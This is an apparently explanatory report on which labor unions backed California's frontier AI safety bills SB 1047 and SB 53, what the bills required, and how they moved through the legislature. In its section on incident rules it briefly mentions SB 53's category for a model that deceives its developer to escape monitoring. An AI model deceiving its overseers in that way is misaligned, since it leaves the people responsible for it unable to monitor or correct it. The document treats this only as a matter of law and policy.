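# Union support for California's frontier AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

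## What did SB 1047 and SB 53 require, and how does a union back a bill in Sacramento?

In 2024 and 2025 the California legislature passed two bills addressing the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models could cause mass deaths or comparable damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the "author" of both, California's term for the legislator who carries a bill. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first of them, SB 1047, whose full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, most of which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to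 SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

Labor unions supported both bills, though neither has a provision on layoffs, wages or digital replicas, the computer-generated imitations of a performer's voice or likeness that worry actors. The bills deal with workers directly only in their provisions on protecting whistleblowers and on planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

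### The two texts compared

Both bills define the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Only a few well-funded companies could afford that much when the legislature voted. The bills otherwise differ a good deal. Descriptions of SB 1047 also vary because the bill went through ten amended versions between March and August 2024. Early drafts, for instance, would have created a new state division for frontier models and exposed developers to perjury charges, but the August amendments dropped both provisions.

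The relevant texts are the version of SB 1047 that both houses approved, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the signed version of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute; also fine-tuned versions that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; no cost test |
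| Companies | Every developer of a covered model, plus operators of large computing clusters | Every developer of a frontier model for the basic duties; most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous criminal conduct; at least $500 million in damage from the last two; harms of similar gravity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
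| Before training | Cybersecurity protections and a written safety and security protocol | No duty tied to the start of training |
| Before release | Test for critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| After release | Yearly review of safeguards; yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | Yearly review of a published safety framework; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
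| Shutdown | Ability to halt promptly the training and operation of every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audits | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None; the framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
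| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties and liability | Where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat: up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30% for repeats; also damages, punitive damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
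| CalCompute | Planning body of 14, with labor representatives among those eligible; only if funded | Planning body of 14, with three labor seats; only if funded |

The bills differ most on the release of a model. SB 1047 set a standard of conduct, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Suppose a large company's tests show that a finished model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the company could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Under SB 53, the company has to publish a summary of the assessment, avoid misleading statements about it, and follow its own framework. SB 53 does not forbid release after such a result if the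 company's framework allows it.

Under SB 53, a company's framework becomes binding once the company publishes it, and breaking it can bring a fine. But the company decides what goes in it. *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote before the final votes, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and describes its enforcement as much more lenient than SB 1047's. The penalty figures seem to support that comparison. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have capped penalties at $10 million for a first harmful violation and $30 million for a later one, not including damages.

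The bills' incident rules differ in more than their deadlines. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the wider harm amounts to a catastrophe. SB 53 has one category of incident that requires no injury, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

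The whistleblower sections matter most to unions. SB 1047 would have protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and its definition of "employee" included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Amendments to SB 53 in September 2025 removed contractors, so its rules don't protect an outside tester hired to attack a company's model. The staff who are still covered have fairly strong protections. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and a court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. People outside the protected group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations.

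CalCompute, the proposed computing cluster, is the only part of SB 53 that gave organized labor more than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 listed "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations" among the groups from which officials could choose the 14 planners, but guaranteed them no seats. SB 53 reserves three seats for them, which the Speaker of the Assembly fills. Both bills also told the planners to recommend how the cluster could give priority to the existing public-sector workforce. The gain is modest because the planners write a report, the seats are unpaid, and the section has no force until the legislature appropriates money for it.

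### The route through the legislature

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees in the house where it starts. Committee staff write an analysis before each hearing, the author presents the bill, and witnesses may speak for or against it. To move on, the bill needs votes from a majority of the committee's full membership, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

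A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee, as both AI bills did. For SB 53, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports estimates of about $2 million a year for the Department of Justice and $2.5 million for planning CalCompute. Appropriations committees can place such bills on the suspense file, a holding list that they clear in batches. CalMatters' *How does the legislative process work?* describes it as the place where committees kill bills, often with very little explanation. A bill can die there without any legislator voting against it on the floor, so lobbyists are busy in the weeks before a suspense hearing. SB 1047 and SB 53 each went onto the file twice, once in each house, and came off both times.

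After a bill passes one house, the other house repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The dates and counts below for SB 1047 come from FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and those for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

| Step | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
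|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 7 | January 7 |
| Senate policy committees | April 2, 9–0; April 23, 11–0 | March 25, 13–0; April 8, 13–0 |
| Senate suspense file | On May 6; off May 16, 5–0 | On April 21; off May 23, 6–0 |
| Senate floor | May 21, 32–1 | May 28, 37–0 |
| Assembly policy committees | June 18, 8–0; July 2, 9–1 | July 1, 12–0; July 16, 10–0 |
| Assembly suspense file | On August 7; off August 15, 11–3 | On August 20; off August 29, 11–1 |
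| Further policy hearing after late amendments | None | September 11, 12–1 |
| Assembly floor | August 28, 48–16 | September 12, 59–7 |
| Senate concurrence | August 29, 30–9 | September 13, 29–8 |
| Sent to the governor | September 9 | September 23 |
| Governor's decision | September 29, veto | September 29, signature |

Two of the SB 53 vote counts differ between sources. The recorded Assembly vote is 59–7, but the Senate's floor analysis gives it as 45–7, with a note that no roll call was available yet. For the July 16 committee vote, LegiScan has 10–0 in its roll call list and 9–0 in its bill history, and the committee's later analysis has 10–0.

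Counting only "no" votes understates the resistance to a bill. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all the seats in a house to pass, which is 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, no matter how many members vote. Not voting therefore hurts a bill as much as voting against it, but offends the bill's supporters less. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote on SB 1047, and 14 did not vote on SB 53. Some were presumably absent, but members who don't vote are a natural target for a union's lobbyist because many of them have taken no public side.

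Once a bill reaches the governor, he can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He normally has 12 days to decide, or 30 for bills passed at the end of a session, according to a chart from the City of Cupertino. Newsom took 20 days to decide on SB 1047 and six on SB 53. He said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of their use.

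The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in each house, as the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* shows. That takes 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate, with 30, but only 48 in the Assembly. Even if every supporter had been willing to defy a governor of their own party, Wiener would have needed six more. The bill's recorded history ends with consideration of the veto pending, and no override vote followed. Overrides are "extremely rare", according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. In practice, a union that wanted either bill to become law had to win over the governor as well as some 60 or more legislators.

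### What a union can do for a bill

News reports tend to say that a union "backed" a bill, and the word covers very different amounts of effort.

The easiest way for a union to back a bill is to register support. A staff member files a position with the committee, and the union's name goes on an alphabetical list at the end of the bill analysis. In the September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the state council of the Iron Workers appears between Design It for US, a youth campaign on technology, and a company called EarningsStream. The list doesn't show how much each group did to support the bill. Positions can also be out of date, and committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to revise theirs after the latest amendments.

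A letter takes more work, because someone has to write down the union's reasons and an officer has to sign it. Committee staff may quote the letter in their bill analysis, which every committee member can read, but space is limited. For SB 53, the supporting letter that the privacy committee's staff quoted came from Anthropic, an AI company that would have to obey the law, not from a union. After a bill passes, the union addresses its letter to the governor instead, and the letter's influence depends on what the governor wants or fears from the union.

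To testify, a union has to send someone to Sacramento for a day. Committee chairs usually give a couple of main witnesses on each side a few minutes, and everyone else states a name, an organization and a position at the microphone. A main witness can answer questions and change how members understand a bill. The other speakers register their organizations' positions in public, which adds roughly the same information as the printed list.

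A small nonprofit can do everything described so far, but a union can also mobilize its members. It can fill a hallway on the day of a vote, put well-known members in front of cameras, or ask thousands of people to call their own representatives. It cannot do this for every bill it likes, because each appeal uses up some of the members' patience, and leaders will want to save that for contracts and for bills about pay and staffing.

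A union can go beyond supporting a bill and sponsor it. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes a bill and campaigns for it, often helping to draft the text, negotiate amendments and find witnesses. Unions sponsor many bills that affect their members' livelihoods. SEIU California, for example, sponsored the 2023 law that set a $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers. No union sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. The Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode, a youth organization concerned with AI, sponsored SB 1047. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53.

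A union commits the most when it makes its election help, such as donations, endorsements and door-knocking by members, depend on a legislator's vote. Explicitly trading a contribution for a vote is a crime, so a union has to imply the connection through endorsement interviews and scorecards that show how each legislator voted on the union's priorities. This kind of support is probably the one legislators care about most and the hardest to observe from outside. If a union supports a bill but leaves it off its scorecard, legislators risk little election help by voting against it.

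Three labor organizations with different strengths come up most often in the history of the two bills. The California Labor Federation, formally the California Federation of Labor Unions, is the state body of the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of American unions. Its affiliates have about 2.3 million members. It endorses candidates, coordinates its affiliates' election work and keeps a legislative scorecard. Its leader, Lorena Gonzalez, is a former Assembly member who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides which bills leave that house's suspense file.

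SEIU California is the state council of the Service Employees International Union. It has more than 700,000 members, including home-care workers, janitors, hospital staff, and state and county employees. Many of them depend on the state budget for their pay, so the union has an ongoing reason to lobby in Sacramento. It is also one of the largest political spenders in California.

SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 screen actors, broadcasters and other performers across the United States. It is much smaller than the other two and deals mostly with studios, not the state. Its advantage is its famous members. When they speak about a bill, newspapers that would ignore a committee hearing cover it. Many SAG-AFTRA members also live and work in Los Angeles, where the film industry is a large employer.

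## Why did SAG-AFTRA back SB 1047, and what did it do for the bill?

SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 late in the process. Its letter asking Governor Newsom to sign the bill became public in September 2024, after the legislature had passed it. The union had spent the previous year bargaining and lobbying over a different problem, the use of AI to copy performers, and it presented that experience as a reason to worry about much larger harms. Its best-known members then campaigned for the bill in their own names, more visibly than the union itself did.

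### From a strike to two state laws

In 2023 SAG-AFTRA's film and television actors went on strike for 118 days. With enough recordings of an actor, a studio can use AI to generate scenes the actor never performed, and many actors feared losing work to these copies. In his Verge article *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) wrote that AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before creating a digital replica and to pay for using it.

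The union was concerned about AI copies before the strike. In 2019 its then executive director, David White, asked Newsom to sign AB 602, which would penalize people who made or distributed sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake videos) without the consent of the person shown. White complained of a digital world in which "technology is weaponized", according to Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing ‘Deep Fake’ Videos* (2019).

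A union contract binds only the employers that sign it, so in 2024 SAG-AFTRA sponsored two bills to put similar protections into state law. AB 2602 bars a company from using a digital replica for work the performer could have done in person if the contract doesn't specify the intended uses and the performer negotiated it without a lawyer or union. AB 1836 requires anyone using a digital replica of a dead performer to get the estate's consent, and it removes earlier exemptions for film and television.

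SAG-AFTRA helped draft AB 1836 and AB 2602. On July 2, it sent its Los Angeles president, Jodi Long, to testify for AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill 11–0. When AB 2602 passed the Senate 37–1 on August 27, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, called it one of the union's "top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). On August 28, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, video game performers from the union were picketing in Burbank in a separate strike over AI.

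The film studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association, at first opposed the replica bills, arguing that they would stifle innovation and lead to costly lawsuits, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024). Deadline reported that the association was neutral by the time the bills reached Newsom. AB 2602 probably changed little for the studios, because they had already accepted similar terms to end the strike. Their neutrality also made the decision easier for Newsom, who could please the actors without fighting the studios. SB 1047, by contrast, still had determined opponents in the technology industry when it reached him.

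### The letter to Newsom

On September 10, the day after SB 1047 reached Newsom, SAG-AFTRA posted on X calling on its members to support the bill. The next day The Verge published the union's letter to the governor alongside Lovely's *One of California’s most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* (2024).

In its letter to Newsom, the union wrote that "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and cited the pornographic deepfakes made of its members without their consent and the theft of their likenesses. It said SB 1047 would require developers to test for AI-enabled disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons, and to safeguard against them. The union concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to "protect our members and the public", and it called the bill "a measured first step".

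Signing SB 1047 would probably not have prevented any of the abuses the union described. People can make a pornographic deepfake or clone a voice with a small, cheap model, while the bill dealt only with very expensive models and harm on a mass scale.

The union's case therefore rests on an analogy between the harms its members already knew and those AI researchers were predicting. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who sat on the union's board and had helped negotiate the end of the strike, told Lovely, "We're the canaries in the coal mine." Performers ran into harmful uses of AI early because their faces and voices were valuable and easy to copy, and the rest of the public could expect its own problems later. The performers' experience is evidence that companies will release AI tools before anyone has dealt with the foreseeable abuses. That seems a fair reason to want rules in advance,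 but it is much weaker evidence that the particular rules in SB 1047, such as yearly audits and a shutdown capability, were the right ones.

The union called the bill a "measured first step." "Measured" was a reply to opponents, who were warning that the bill would drive AI companies out of California, and "first step" left the union free to ask for more later.

The letter came after the legislature's final votes, so it could influence only the governor, and it was too late for the union to ask for amendments. By contrast, SAG-AFTRA had been involved in the replica bills since the drafting.

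The committee records from earlier in the year show little sign of SAG-AFTRA. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2 hearing mentioned support from labor organizations, but its summary didn't name them. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary singled out only one supporter, an advocacy group called the Future Society. SAG-AFTRA could still have registered a position by then, but Lovely described it in September as one of the latest groups to weigh in, and later wrote that it "wasn't initially clear" how hard the union would push. If the union had registered support earlier, it had not publicized it much.

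SAG-AFTRA's support came late, but it could still influence Newsom because he had not made up his mind. He said in mid-September that a decision on such a bill could depend on "who the last person on the call was".

### What the union did and what its members did

News coverage of "Hollywood" support for SB 1047 tended not to distinguish SAG-AFTRA's actions from those of individual actors who were members. The table lists them separately.

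| Date in 2024 | SAG-AFTRA as an organization | Leaders and members in their own names |
|---|---|---|
| September 10–11 | Post on X; letter to Newsom becomes public | |
| September 17 | Hosts the signing of AB 2602 and AB 1836 | |
| Before September 24 | | At least 11 members post messages or videos for SB 1047 |
| September 24 | Joins a public letter for a different AI bill, AB 2013 | Union officers and board members sign the artists' letter for SB 1047; Sean Astin sends Newsom a letter of his own |
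| September 29 | Statement after the veto | Four officers and board members offer interviews through the bill's sponsors |

On September 17 Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters, beside the union's president, the actor Fran Drescher. The union published photographs and warm thanks. Crabtree-Ireland said its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, had helped secure the governor's approval by contacting his office about the bills. Newsom had still not acted on SB 1047 and was telling reporters that he was undecided.

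A person in touch with the bill's celebrity supporters told Lovely anonymously that some of them felt "Newsom has played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare at that ceremony so that people would think he had dealt with AI. Others, the person said, still trusted him to do the right thing. The signings can be explained without a trick, because both bills were popular and the studios no longer opposed them. But the order of events did weaken the union's bargaining position. By September 17 it already had the two laws it had worked hardest for, so Newsom could veto SB 1047 and still have given the actors something.

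A week later, on September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI...* (2024) lists Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams among the signatories. Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland and Joely Fisher also signed, as did 12 members of the union's national board, by Lovely's count.

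The artists thanked Newsom for the replica laws, then wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. They also told him, "We voted for you," an appeal that a union can't easily make in its own name. Several had supported him in other ways too. Mark Ruffalo had opposed the 2021 attempt to recall him, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

It is debatable whether this letter counts as the union's work. The signatories included the president, the chief negotiator and 12 board members, which would have made the leadership's position clear to Newsom. But many of the signatories were directors, producers and writers, and they all signed for themselves. SAG-AFTRA did add its own name to a joint letter that day, but it was for AB 2013, a bill on the data that companies use to train AI. The Transparency Coalition (2024), a group that campaigns for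 disclosure about AI systems, listed the union among the organizations asking Newsom to sign that bill.

Individual members also campaigned for the bill. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Alyssa Milano and Piper Perabo were among those who posted videos or messages. Sean Astin, the *Lord of the Rings* actor and board member who later became the union's president, published a detailed letter to Newsom in which he mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration. Astin argued that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models and computing clusters.

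The bill's sponsors offered the actors help. Their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, asked "creators and influencers" to record short videos and offered them talking points, draft scripts and feedback. It isn't clear which of the actors, if any, accepted. The sponsors may have been less involved in the artists' letter, which was written by one of its signatories, according to Lovely's anonymous source.

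More artists signed in the last days before the decision, bringing the sponsors' count to over 180 by September 29 (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The press release also offered journalists interviews with Fisher, Astin, George and a fourth board member, Frances Fisher.

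Newsom vetoed the bill that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* quoted a SAG-AFTRA spokesperson, who said the dangers of AI were "already being experienced" and regulation was urgent to avoid the "inevitable catastrophes that come with unchecked tech". The union promised to keep working for safer AI. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson didn't criticize Newsom. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, was much blunter and blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". The union's restraint isn't surprising, since the ceremony at its headquarters had taken place twelve days earlier and the union would need Newsom's signature again.

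### Which motives the documents support

The clearest reason in SAG-AFTRA's own statements for backing SB 1047 is what AI had already done to its members. The union's letter to Newsom starts with this, and it matches the union's record since 2019.

SAG-AFTRA's statements also suggest a wider concern for public safety, though any organization that wants a governor's signature will naturally describe its request as good for everyone. Its letter mentioned infrastructure attacks and biological weapons, and its statement after the veto mentioned catastrophes. At the September 17 ceremony for two laws about performers, Drescher said that AI threatened workers in every industry and that nobody should introduce a technology "without extreme caution". The timing of the letter is perhaps better evidence. SAG-AFTRA pressed Newsom on SB 1047 while its own two bills were still on his desk. If the union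 had cared only about digital replicas, it would have had some reason to keep quiet until he signed them, although the risk was small because both bills were popular and Newsom had little to gain by punishing the actors.

Individual members expressed much stronger distrust of large technology companies than the union did in the passages of its letter that Lovely quoted, which hardly mention the companies. The artists' letter attacked the bill's "billionaire opponents" and "Silicon Valley giants", and Joely Fisher told Lovely that "putting guardrails on Big Tech won't stifle innovation". Actors had a recent reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI had been accused a few months earlier of imitating Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT.

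Coalition-building is the hardest motive to judge because most of the evidence is about other people's efforts to recruit the union. The Verge obtained SAG-AFTRA's letter together with similar ones from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee that supports progressive women. The three letters arrived at once, which suggests that somebody coordinated them. Lovely thought these groups saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition behind the bill, even though the bill didn't address their central concerns. There is no sign that the sponsors promised SAG-AFTRA anything in return.

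SAG-AFTRA's record doesn't fit well with the explanation that it backed SB 1047 simply because it disliked AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten read the union's letter to Newsom that way in an account of the campaign based on anonymous supporters of the bill. It said the union was angry about copied voices and lost jobs and would have supported "basically any anti-AI legislation". But most of the 18 other state and federal bills on the union's 2024 list of AI legislation were about replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and Lovely reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that it had backed. A union willing to support anything that might slow AI down would have had many other chances, since California's legislature passed more than 40 AI bills that year.

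The explanation fits some individual members better. The Daily Dot reported that Ruffalo warned of the "worst harms of AI" in one video and listed terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes together in the accompanying post. For him, catastrophic risk seems to have been part of a broader complaint.

### Do actors know enough about AI risk?

Critics of the celebrity campaign mainly objected that the celebrities didn't understand the subject. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the bill, made this objection after the veto in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He wrote that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI". He added that some of them dismissed the risk but supported SB 1047 anyway because they liked anything that hurt AI.

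Ball had a point about some of them. The comedian Adam Conover said in his video for the bill that much of the talk about a "robot uprising" was "fluff and BS and marketing". But he also said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. SB 1047 also covered people who use AI for cyberattacks or to make weapons, and someone can take that danger seriously while doubting that AI systems will rebel.

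The first of the supporters' two answers was that the actors had studied the bill. Lovely's anonymous source said that many had read all of it and formed opinions on specific provisions. The source was friendly and the claim is hard to check, although Astin's letter shows that at least one actor understood what set the bill apart from the other bills. Astral Codex Ten had doubts about the union's letter but thought the artists' letter showed a more specific interest in catastrophic risk. It also noted that Gordon-Levitt had long been involved in effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI safety, and was married to a former OpenAI board member.

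The artists also pointed Newsom to people who had worked in AI. They cited a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. George cited Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who supported the bill and had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

I think this second answer is the better one. -- 

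Ball also feared that AI safety advocates, having lost with a narrow bill, would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and other critics of technology and become a general anti-AI movement. Astral Codex Ten was more open to such allies. It argued that people on the left had long suspected safety advocates of working for the technology companies, and that the fight over SB 1047 had given them a reason to think otherwise.

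## Which other unions backed SB 1047?

At least two other labor organizations backed SB 1047 before the legislature's final votes in August 2024. The state council of the Iron Workers registered support by late March and SEIU California by mid-June. The bill's sponsors also claimed the support of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery and food-processing workers, and of the California Labor Federation, but the main evidence for this is the sponsors' own claim.

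The sponsors named all four unions, along with SAG-AFTRA, in their press release after the veto, but gave no dates and didn't describe what each union had done. SEIU had the most confirmed involvement of the four, but it consisted only of a registered position and two brief appearances at hearings.

### Dating the unions' support

The support lists in the committee analyses give a rough check on the sponsors' claim. BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, lists 12 analyses of the bill by legislative staff in 2024. The first Senate committee analysis is dated March 29, and the first Assembly committee analysis is dated June 17.

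| Labor organization | Senate list, March 29 | Assembly list, June 17 | Spoke at the Assembly policy hearings | Public reasons for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | Yes | No | No | None found |
| SEIU California | No | Yes | June 18 and July 2 | None found |
| UFCW | No | No | No | None found |
| California Labor Federation | No | No | No | None found |
| SAG-AFTRA | No | No | No | Letter to Newsom in September |

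The March list in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) has 41 names, including the three sponsors. Most of the others are AI safety groups, startups and investors. The only union is the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity, so the "labor organizations" in the staff's summary seem to have been just this one union.

The Iron Workers supported SB 1047 when it was much stricter than the version that passed. At that point, the bill still included the perjury penalty and would have let a court order a company to delete a model. The union's reasons aren't on record. If anything, a construction union might have worried that the bill could reduce investment in data centers, which its members help build.

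By June the Iron Workers were missing from the list of supporters in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). I doubt the union had withdrawn its support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, was missing too, yet its representative spoke for the bill at the hearing the next day. So was Imbue, an AI startup that the sponsors still counted as a supporter in September. Most likely some groups that had written to the Senate committee didn't write again to the Assembly one, or wrote too late. The Iron Workers also registered support for SB 53 the following year, so they had probably not turned against this kind of bill.

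It is harder to date when UFCW and the Labor Federation backed the bill. Neither was on the March or June list, and nobody spoke for them at the Assembly's two policy hearings. They could have registered support during the summer, since staff wrote five more analyses between July 1 and the final votes. Or they could have written to Newsom in September, as SAG-AFTRA did.

If the Federation supported the bill before the veto, it doesn't seem to have publicized its support much. On September 24 Lovely named SEIU and SAG-AFTRA among the bill's "powerful supporters" in The Verge, together with Elon Musk and the Latino Community Foundation. A reporter who knew that the state's main labor federation was campaigning for the bill would probably have mentioned it. The sponsors' September campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, linked to an article about SAG-AFTRA's letter and mentioned no other union.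 This is weak evidence about when the Federation began supporting the bill, because the Federation may have lobbied in private, but it counts against a public campaign.

The sponsors' list also makes labor's support look a little broader than it was. UFCW, the Iron Workers and SAG-AFTRA all belong to the AFL-CIO, as do the Labor Federation's affiliates, so adding up the five organizations' memberships would count many workers twice.

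### SEIU at the two hearings

SEIU California joined the bill's listed supporters between March 29 and June 17. The only other new names on the June list were Chapman University and the Latino Community Foundation. The Senate passed the bill on May 21, so SEIU may have joined after that vote, but it was on record before any Assembly committee acted.

SEIU's lobbyist, Kimberly Rosenberger, spoke in support of SB 1047 at the June 18 hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She had missed the supporters' turn and spoke after the opponents, explaining that she was "trying to be in two places at once".

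On July 2, Terry Brennand told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that SEIU California supported the bill, and said nothing more about it. No other union spoke for the bill at either hearing.

Brennand had already spoken that morning on a bill that affected SEIU's members more directly. SB 827 would have strengthened the inspector general of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, by giving the office subpoena power and better access to records. SEIU and other unions had opposed it, and the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that they used their opposition to get the bill's author to accept amendments. These required the inspector general to tell employees of their right to have a union representative present at an interview, and to seek their voluntary cooperation before issuing a subpoena. Brennand then withdrew SEIU's opposition, and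 representatives of two other unions withdrew theirs.

The same SEIU lobbyist dealt with SB 827 and SB 1047 on the same morning. SEIU had withheld its support for SB 827 until the text changed, but it had no comparable fight with SB 1047's author. Its public role on SB 1047 was to add a large organization's name to the list of supporters.

SEIU may have asked for changes to the bill in private. The June summary of the bill listed people from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector among the consultants who would plan CalCompute. There was no mention of unions, but the version that passed in August had the provisions on labor representatives and the public-sector workforce. SEIU represents many public employees and was already a registered supporter, so it had a motive and an opportunity to request these changes. But I haven't found evidence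 of who did, and another union or Wiener's staff could have proposed them.

SEIU's reasons for supporting the bill are also unclear. The June analysis doesn't quote a letter from the union. The whistleblower protections would have appealed to almost any union. SEIU might also have supported the bill as a favor to Wiener or one of the sponsors, which is common in Sacramento and rarely documented.

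### How the sponsors built the coalition

The three sponsors supported the bill for quite different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization does AI safety research, warned of catastrophe and cited a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice spoke for young people who would have to live with the technology. Economic Security California Action, which works on economic justice, worried about the power of a few large companies.

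Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Economic Security's argument at length. Economic Security argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large AI models, and also owned businesses that depended on them. The three companies could therefore favor some competitors over others, putting small companies at a disadvantage. The bill at that stage would have required developers of the largest models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and banned unlawful price discrimination.

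This argument probably made the bill easier for unions to support. Union leaders already think a great deal about employers that are too powerful, and they could support SB 1047 because of that concern without first accepting that AI might kill large numbers of people.

The growth of the coalition fits this explanation. In March it consisted mainly of people who worked on AI or invested in it. By the July 2 hearing, the supporters who spoke included SEIU, Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity, a group concerned with the technology industry's effects on workers and housing. An economic justice group is a more natural ally for these organizations than a research center or a youth movement. But this evidence is circumstantial, because the hearing transcripts and committee analyses don't show who approached SEIU or any other union, and Wiener had his own relationships with labor after years in the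 legislature.

Economic Security didn't present the bill as a labor issue when its main witness, Ari Kagan, testified on June 18. Kagan, who had founded a startup that made donation software for nonprofits, spent his two minutes on large-scale dangers, such as an attack that disabled California's electric grid or another global pandemic, and didn't mention workers. He argued that voluntary promises would cause responsible AI companies to fall behind competitors that took fewer precautions.

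The sponsors gave none of their four main witness places across the two Assembly hearings to a union. Two went to leaders of Encode Justice, one to Kagan, and one to Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. This was reasonable, because opponents were telling legislators that the bill was technically unworkable and would ruin startups, and a researcher and a founder could answer those claims better than a union official. Wiener's opening speech on June 18 was about safety and innovation. He mentioned the whistleblower protections briefly and didn't mention organized labor.

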